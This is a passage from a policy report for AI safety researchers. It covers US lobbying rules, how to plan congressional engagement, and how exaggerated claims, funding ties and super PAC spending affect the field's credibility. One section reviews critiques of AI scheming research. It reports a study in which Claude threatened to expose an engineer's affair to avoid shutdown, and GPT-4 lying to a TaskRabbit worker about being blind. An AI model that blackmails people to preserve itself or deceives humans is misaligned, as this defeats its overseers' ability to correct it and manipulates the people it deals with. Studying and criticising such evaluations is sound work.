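A charity that spends $4 million a year, which is plausible for a group of about 20 researchers, is in the fourth row. It is $2.5 million over the $1.5 million mark, so its limit is:

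$225,000 + (5% × $2,500,000) = $225,000 + $125,000 = $350,000

A charity may spend up to a quarter of the $350,000 on grassroots lobbying. If it spent the full $87,500 on a public campaign, it would have $262,500 left for direct lobbying.

The penalty for a small mistake is mild: a tax of 25 per cent on the excess. If the charity spent $400,000 on lobbying, it would owe $12,500. It can also owe tax for exceeding the grassroots limit alone, as the text of the law published by ChangeLab Solutions shows. Spending $100,000 on a public campaign would cost it $3,125 in tax even if it did no other lobbying. It would lose its exemption only if its average spending over four years exceeded 150 per cent of either limit. If the limits stayed the same, that would be more than $525,000 a year in total, or $131,250 on grassroots lobbying.

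Both staff time spent on lobbying and payments to lobbyists count toward a group's lobbying limit. If a researcher spends a day helping to prepare for a meeting about a bill, the group should record that day's pay as a lobbying expense. Money the group gives a partner to lobby generally counts against the group's own limit.

### Registration, and the rules in Britain

The Lobbying Disclosure Act separately requires some groups to register with Congress and report their lobbying. A group must register if it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter and has an employee who makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least 20 per cent of their working time on lobbying over three months. The $16,000 threshold has applied since January 2025 and rises with inflation every four years. The Act also counts lobbying of senior executive branch officials. States have their own registers,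 so a group that works on bills in California or New York may have to register there too.

Suppose a specialist costs $200,000 a year and spends a quarter of their time on lobbying, which comes to $12,500 a quarter. If researchers' help and travel add $5,000 a quarter, the group spends $17,500 and has to register. That comes to $70,000 a year, a fifth of its tax limit, so a group of this size is likely to need to register long before it risks a tax penalty. If the specialist mostly explains findings and rarely discusses a bill, the group may not need to register or worry about the limit, but it will need good records to show that.

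Britain has no equivalent percentage limit. A charity in England and Wales can campaign for a change in the law if this supports its charitable purposes, but campaigning can't be its only continuing activity, and it can't support a political party. The UK register of lobbyists covers consultants who contact ministers or the most senior civil servants for paying clients. It doesn't cover a group's own staff or meetings with backbench MPs. Scotland's rules are stricter, and a group with ten or more employees generally has to register if its staff lobby members of the Scottish Parliament face to face.

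### A first year for a group of 20 researchers

A group that starts in January 2027 should first hire one person who has helped take a technology bill through a committee. TechCongress asks applicants for a policy memo, and Horizon gives its applicants a short paid work test. The group can combine these by asking each finalist to write one page for a particular office, using one of the group's papers and a real bill. A former staffer can judge whether the office would use the page, and the paper's main researcher can mark the page's errors. The group should prefer a candidate who makes technical mistakes but accepts corrections over one who defends a catchy but inaccurate sentence.

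The new specialist should report to the group's director, since a communications manager may want a more exciting claim. One researcher should spend about a day a week with the specialist, attending meetings and learning how legislative offices work. This trains a second person for a fifth of the cost of a full-time post, and the group keeps some of its contacts if the specialist leaves. A partner can run any campaign for a particular bill until the group decides whether to lobby.

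For the first two months the specialist should mostly read the group's work and talk to the people who did it. The group should use that time to agree how it will check claims before release:

- The specialist marks every factual claim in the draft, including the ones in the headline and the covering email.
- The researcher who did the work checks each claim against the results and says how far it applies, for example to one model under one set of test conditions.
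- A colleague from another project looks for a reasonable reading on which the claim would be false.
- The specialist moves any recommendation out of the findings and labels it as the group's judgement.

Either researcher should be able to stop a release, but both should have to answer within two working days, because an office preparing for a hearing can't wait as long as a journal review takes.

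The group also needs a short list of offices. The AI bills of 2025 and 2026 mostly went to five committees: House Energy and Commerce; House Science, Space and Technology; House Homeland Security; Senate Commerce; and Senate Homeland Security, whose subcommittee held the September hearing on AI agents. The list could have 15 offices, three from each committee: the chair, the most senior member of the other party and one other interested member. Some of the interested members could come from the House's bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. The group should revise the list in the spring, once it is clear which committees have received the new bills.

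From March, the specialist can take one-page summaries of the group's most useful findings to those offices. Two or three summaries are enough for the year. Each should cover what the researchers tested, what happened, what the result doesn't establish and whom to call. Bringing a summary to a meeting is better than emailing it to all 535 offices, since emailed briefs achieved little in the experiments with state legislators.

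The number of meetings is a bad target because visits to junior staff can always raise it. The group should choose other measures in January and write them down:

| Measure | A reasonable result by December |
|---|---|
| Offices that come back with a question of their own | 5 of the 15 |
| Written requests from a committee | 1 |
| Public documents that use the group's findings correctly, such as a bill, a letter or a hearing question | 2 |
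| Research projects that changed because of something an office asked | 1 |
| Factual errors that someone outside finds in a released page | None |

These numbers are guesses for a group with no track record, and a quiet or busy year in Congress could make any of them too high or too low. They also can't prove that the group caused anything, since an office may ask a question because of something it read in the news. But they are harder to inflate than a count of meetings. If no office has followed up by the summer, the specialist should ask two or three friendly staffers why, and change the pages or the list before arranging more meetings.

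TechCongress will open applications for January 2028 at about the same time. By then the group should know whether it can spare the researcher who has been going to meetings, and whether that researcher wants to go.

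## How can poor policy engagement harm the field's credibility?

A House staffer who handles AI along with several other issues has little time to tell one AI safety group from another. If one group exaggerates a result or publishes a carelessly drafted bill, the next group to visit may be blamed for it. Critics have often seized on such mistakes since 2023, but legislators who changed position because of one are much harder to find.

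### Claims about biological weapons

In 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, published a policy paper arguing that some future models might be too dangerous to release openly, partly because they could help people make biological weapons. *Propaganda or Science*, an essay published that autumn, checked every citation its writer could find for the biological weapons claim and concluded that none gave good evidence for it.

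The writer set two tests. An AI model has to provide information that people can't easily find elsewhere, and a lack of information has to be one of the main things stopping an attacker. Some of the cited papers only speculated about this. Anthropic's statements summarised its findings without showing the data. In the most widely cited experiment, students without graduate training in science used chatbots to find out how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four pathogens and gave some advice on obtaining them. But no comparison group used a search engine instead, so the experiment couldn't show that chatbots made this information any easier to find.

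A follow-up study with an open model also lacked a comparison group. One of its researchers replied that adding one would have made the work more rigorous, and that the study didn't show that current open models increased the risk. The researcher still expected future models to increase it, because they would act as cheap expert tutors. The essay also overclaimed. It described the policy paper as calling for a ban on powerful open models, but commenters pointed to a footnote saying that existing models were not necessarily too risky.

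*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provided better evidence in February 2026. It describes a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could search the internet, and about half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

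So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If their model is right, there is a 95 per cent chance that the true figure is in that range. People with AI also got further at almost every step, though both groups called YouTube their most helpful resource.

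*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a much larger effect on problems solved at a computer, where novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The difference between the two results suggests that hands-on skill, which the essay's second test was about, is a large part of what novices lack.

A specialist who told a senator in 2023 that chatbots had already made biological weapons easier to build was claiming more than anyone knew. Saying now that the trial proved AI harmless would be just as wrong, because its results are compatible with AI more than doubling a novice's chance of success, and the models it used are more than a year old.

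The dispute damaged trust among people who follow the field closely. The essay pointed out that Open Philanthropy had funded most of the groups behind the research. In *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter thought this was the essay's most important charge. The commenter wasn't sure it was true, but thought Open Philanthropy didn't deserve support if it had funded weak science, whether carelessly or on purpose. Legislators don't seem to have lost interest in the risk. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, both written later, still count a model's help with a weapon among the catastrophes they cover.

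### Experiments on scheming

Scientists inside government were among the critics of research on AI deception. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), written entirely by scientists at the UK's AI Security Institute, examined studies of "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people didn't intend.

"Lessons from a Chimp: AI 'Scheming' and the Quest for Ape Language" compares studies of AI scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The researchers were close to their animals and tended to remember the best moments, such as when a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange with his chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Funders withdrew from the field after he published his findings.

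Summerfield and colleagues argued that much of the scheming research relied on anecdotes, that many studies had no hypothesis or control condition, that researchers lacked a clear theory of what would count as scheming, and that they often overstated their findings. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 pretended to be blind so that a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, would solve a test meant to keep out bots. People who retell it often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model.

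The lack of controls matters because a frightening scenario can make ordinary behaviour look sinister. A model told both to finish a task at all costs and to shut itself down may do either. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story, such as one in which a model has instructions to recommend one dessert and then gets information that another is better. If its choices vary there too, the shutdown result may show only that models handle contradictory instructions inconsistently.

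Congress had already heard about one of the experiments, Anthropic's blackmail study, which Neal Dunn cited at the China hearing in June 2025, a month before the critique. In that study, Claude learned from fictional emails that a man planned to shut it down and was having an affair, then threatened to expose him. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that the researchers had deliberately closed off milder options, for instance by telling a model that the chief executive was on a plane and out of reach.

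Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, said he wanted to educate people with a demonstration that was "as shockingly harmful as possible". He argued that the model could still have accepted being replaced. Evan Hubinger, who also worked on the study, said the team had always made clear that it was a stress test, and that researchers weren't necessarily to blame when others misread their results. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research felt that critics were lumping his work in with weaker studies. But Summerfield and colleagues had praised his control condition, and they said their criticisms didn't apply to every paper.

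A demonstration like Lynch's can show that a behaviour is possible, but a legislator who hears about it will probably assume that the model tends to behave that way. One sentence about how the researchers set up the demonstration would correct that. Harry Mayne, a researcher at Oxford, accepts frightening demonstrations as a way to persuade policymakers, as long as nobody confuses them with scientific measurements.

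The critique also let David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, quote government scientists in support of his existing opposition to heavy regulation. He said it showed that the evaluations rested on "a flawed methodology, effectively designed to grab headlines". Other policymakers still supported testing, and Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill on government testing two months later.

Transformer reports that Mayne and his colleagues reviewed 445 evaluations from many areas of AI and found that papers frequently claimed more than their evidence supported, so AI safety researchers are not unusually careless. But a safety group may want its tests to decide whether a company can release a product, and the company could challenge that decision in court. Apollo Research wrote in January 2024 that evaluations weren't yet good enough to withstand such a challenge.

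### A model bill and its critics

In April 2024, Green-Lowe's group, the Center for AI Policy, released its draft of a federal AI law. Its *Model Legislation* (2024) lists permits for developers, monitoring of hardware, changes to civil liability, a new government office and emergency powers. The group called the bill "sweeping" in its announcement, quoted in thezvi's review *RTFB*. Politico Pro noted that the bill had no sponsors in Congress, in a passage included in *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024).

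Neil Chilson, a technology policy analyst, attacked the bill in the libertarian magazine Reason, under the headline "The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI". (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many people in AI safety have links to it.) The Center for AI Policy's *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* (2024) called his article "deeply misleading" and objected in particular to his claim that the bill would broadly regulate harmless systems such as weather forecasting models, which the bill's text explicitly exempted.

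Even if the center was right about the exemption, it had to spend time explaining what its bill didn't do. A draft with permits, chip monitoring and emergency powers gives opponents several provisions to attack. The center had hoped that offices would take whichever parts they liked, but an office that likes only one has to separate it from the rest. The center's defence for publishing a full text is still reasonable, because staffers had been asking people like Orpheus for one.

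The bill probably did the center no lasting harm with Congress. Most bills drafted by outsiders never find a sponsor, and in 2025 several offices invited the center to suggest measures for the defence and spending bills. Legislators' own bills have had drafting problems too, such as the shutdown rule that Wiener had to amend in SB 1047. A group can probably recover from a bad clause by fixing it quickly. Recovering from a headline with a word like "authoritarian" is harder, and other groups that propose licences may have to respond to the same criticism.

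### Who pays for the advice

Chilson's headline was about a movement as well as a bill. Suspicion of the field's donors had been growing since October 2023, when Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon fellowship. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics told Politico that the fellows might draw attention away from present harms and toward speculative dangers, and encourage licensing rules that would favour leading AI companies, some of which had ties to Open Philanthropy.

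Horizon and Open Philanthropy denied that the fellowships served a policy agenda and said that Horizon ran the programme independently. The arrangement wasn't unusual, since outside money also pays for the fellows TechCongress and the AAAS send to Congress. But an office that learns about a donor from a newspaper may suspect that other ties weren't disclosed.

The essay on biological weapons used the same link a few weeks later. It listed grants of about $1.4 million to SecureBio, which employed two of the most-cited experiment's authors, at least $4 million to the Center for AI Safety, and at least $5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI. Its writer conceded that Open Philanthropy might have funded weak studies by accident, but also suggested that it "got what they paid for". When Coxon resigned in September 2026, Cruz and Sacks shared posts with questions about whether nonprofits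 with ties to Anthropic staff had been involved.

These accusations keep recurring, which is the best evidence that they do lasting harm. They don't seem to have reduced demand for fellows, most of whom still receive offers from several offices. Shared funding creates another, less obvious problem. If five groups that depend on the same donor endorse a bill, a sceptical staffer may reasonably count them as one. A group can make this less awkward by naming its main funders on the one-page summary it brings to a meeting.

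### Anthropic and the charge of self-interest

Companies that warn about AI face a harsher accusation because they also sell it. In October 2025, after Jack Clark of Anthropic published an essay about his fear of AI, Sacks wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". (Regulatory capture is when a company gets rules written for its own benefit.) He blamed Anthropic for a wave of state laws that he said was hurting startups.

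Dario Amodei replied a week later. He pointed out that SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He said harming startups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. He also said the company would prefer a single federal standard.

The revenue threshold is a good answer to the claim about startups. It's a weaker answer to the broader charge, because Anthropic had been publishing a risk framework since 2023 and could comply with SB 53 more cheaply than a rival without one. A company can both believe a warning and profit from it, so we can't tell from its motives whether the danger is real.

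There is some evidence that the suspicion has spread. Some Republicans dismissed the warnings of September 2026 as a money grab, and the conservatives in Engagious's focus groups weren't persuaded by warnings from AI executives. The evidence is thin, and these people may have distrusted large technology companies anyway. Still, technical groups that depend on access to companies' models, such as METR and Apollo Research, should expect questions about their independence and have a short, specific answer ready.

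### Rival super PACs

In 2026, AI companies and their executives also put money into congressional elections through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) describes how Leading the Future, which wants lighter regulation, copied a method the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. The opposing network, Public First, supports candidates who want stricter rules.

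| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent backers | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg Brockman of OpenAI | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided at the time of the count | 10 of 17 |
| Alex Bores's primary in New York | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

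Most of these figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The win rates aren't a fair comparison because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Its worst defeat was in South Carolina, which Trump carried by 18 points in 2024. Republican Senator Darline Graham lost there after the network and a linked committee spent $4.1 million to $4.8 million on her campaign, depending on the count. Public First lost the most expensive contest between the two groups when Bores was defeated in June, but it helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53.

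The clearest case in 2026 of political tactics hurting the side that used them comes from the opponents of regulation. Leading the Future defeated Bores, but so many OpenAI employees objected that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million, and in October the investor Ron Conway said he wouldn't give again. According to an Intercept analysis described in HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, but only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election.

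AI safety groups also worry that voters and legislators will come to see the subject as a Democratic cause. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats who campaigned against data centres and technology billionaires and now see their victories as a mandate. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Public First's Democratic candidates did better than its Republicans, several of whom lost. But 2026 was a very bad year for Republicans generally, so their defeats don't show that Public First's support hurt them. Public First also backed Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who has introduced a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear risks.

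The parties had already diverged on regulation before most of this super PAC spending, so it can't be the main cause, but it could make the divide harder to close. Democrats will still need four Republican senators to pass an AI law, and a senator who has just survived an opposition campaign paid for by Anthropic's allies may be less willing to help.

Having more money than the other side doesn't necessarily help a group's reputation. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave half of the $80 million that one part of Public First had raised. Legislators could easily take this for a commercial fight between Anthropic and OpenAI's president. Staff at a research charity should avoid describing a super PAC's victories as their own.

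### Predictions with a date

In July 2023, Amodei warned the Senate of a substantial risk that, within two to three years, AI systems could fill in all the missing steps in a large-scale biological attack if developers didn't add safeguards. Hong and colleagues ran their trial at the start of that period and found that AI gave novices little help in completing the work.

That doesn't make the prediction false, because Amodei was describing a risk if safeguards were missing, and models improved a good deal in the year after the trial. But a senator may remember only "two to three years" and conclude that nothing happened. Sceptics can keep using a failed warning for a very long time, even against people who had nothing to do with it. Omaar told the Senate that CERN still answered questions about black holes on its website 15 years after switching on the Large Hadron Collider.

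Nobody has measured how much credibility AI safety advocates lose when something they predicted doesn't happen by the date they gave. The nearest evidence comes from weather forecasting, where Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes caused more deaths and injuries in areas where forecasters had recently issued more false alarms. The comparison is loose, since legislators aren't deciding whether to take shelter. Amodei himself still seems to be taken seriously, since two of his main rivals quickly backed his call for a slower pace in September 2026.

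More predictions will reach their dates in the next few years. Kokotajlo's guess to senators about automated AI research runs to the end of 2028. The Congress that meets in January will be finishing its term then, so many of the people who heard him will still be there to check. Coxon's warning was about this decade. Giving a probability only partly protects the speaker, because someone who correctly gives a 10 per cent chance of disaster will still look wrong nine times out of ten.

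A witness can reduce the problem by saying what they expect to happen before the forecast date. For example, Kokotajlo might say how much of their own research he expects AI companies to have automated by the end of 2027, and promise to publicly lower his estimate if they fall well short. Senators could then judge his reasoning before the forecast date, and a correction would look like part of the plan.

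### The unilateralist's curse

Most of these mistakes began with a single group or person, though others shared the consequences. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why such mistakes can be common even when everyone means well. Suppose several groups can each take a step that affects all of them, such as running advertisements against an undecided senator, and each acts if it thinks the step would help. One group is enough to make it happen, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic group, which is also the most likely to have overestimated the benefits.

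If the step is in fact harmful, and each of ten groups has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it wise, the chance that at least one goes ahead is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65, or 65 per cent

This assumes that the groups' errors are independent, so one group's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. AI safety groups often read the same forums, share funders and ask the same people for advice, so their errors probably overlap. If they always made the same mistakes, the chance of any group taking the harmful step would be only 10 per cent, but all ten would then take it together. The true chance is probably between 10 and 65 per cent.

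Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that groups in this position share what they know and be willing to defer to one another. The groups could do this by voting, for example. If at least six of the ten had to approve the step, and their errors were independent, they would mistakenly approve it only about once in 7,000 cases. Voting protects much less if all the groups have received the same bad advice.

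The argument applies best to actions that are hard to undo and that outsiders will attribute to the whole field, such as running attack advertisements or publishing a dramatic result before anyone has checked it. It applies less to a routine meeting with one office, where the worst likely outcome is that a staffer thinks less of the visitor.

### The cost of holding back

People who worry about damaging the field can also stop useful work. Orpheus, whom one prominent person had told not to go to Washington, thought concern about newcomers was reasonable. Some people who said they were interested in AI policy didn't understand the basic arguments about how AI could become dangerous, and others had poor social or political judgement.

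But Orpheus and hath also discuss how this concern had become a general habit of discouraging people. Orpheus found the culture "too dismissive of new policy efforts" and thought it had slowed them down considerably. He wanted experienced people to tell newcomers about particular meetings that had gone badly and explain what could go wrong, instead of giving vague warnings. He also worried about people who build influence in Washington and never use it, because they avoid embarrassing anyone but may not achieve anything.

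The unilateralist's curse works in reverse when anyone can veto a plan. Suppose a plan would be useful, and each of five advisers has an independent 30 per cent chance of wrongly opposing it. The group will drop the plan 83 per cent of the time if all five must agree, but 16 per cent of the time if it follows the majority. A newcomer who gives up after one discouraging conversation is in effect giving each adviser a veto.

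Experienced people can also be wrong about what will work. Orpheus helped draft the 2023 statement on extinction risk but doubted that it would achieve much, since another open letter had already called for a pause in AI development. ControlAI, which started without contacts in Parliament, has since built its briefings around that statement. If only well-connected people had been allowed to approach politicians, ControlAI would probably have been told to wait.

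The harm from too much caution is hard to document because nobody records meetings that didn't happen. Orpheus's account is one person's impression of a few months in 2023, and the people who discouraged newcomers may also have prevented some bad briefings.
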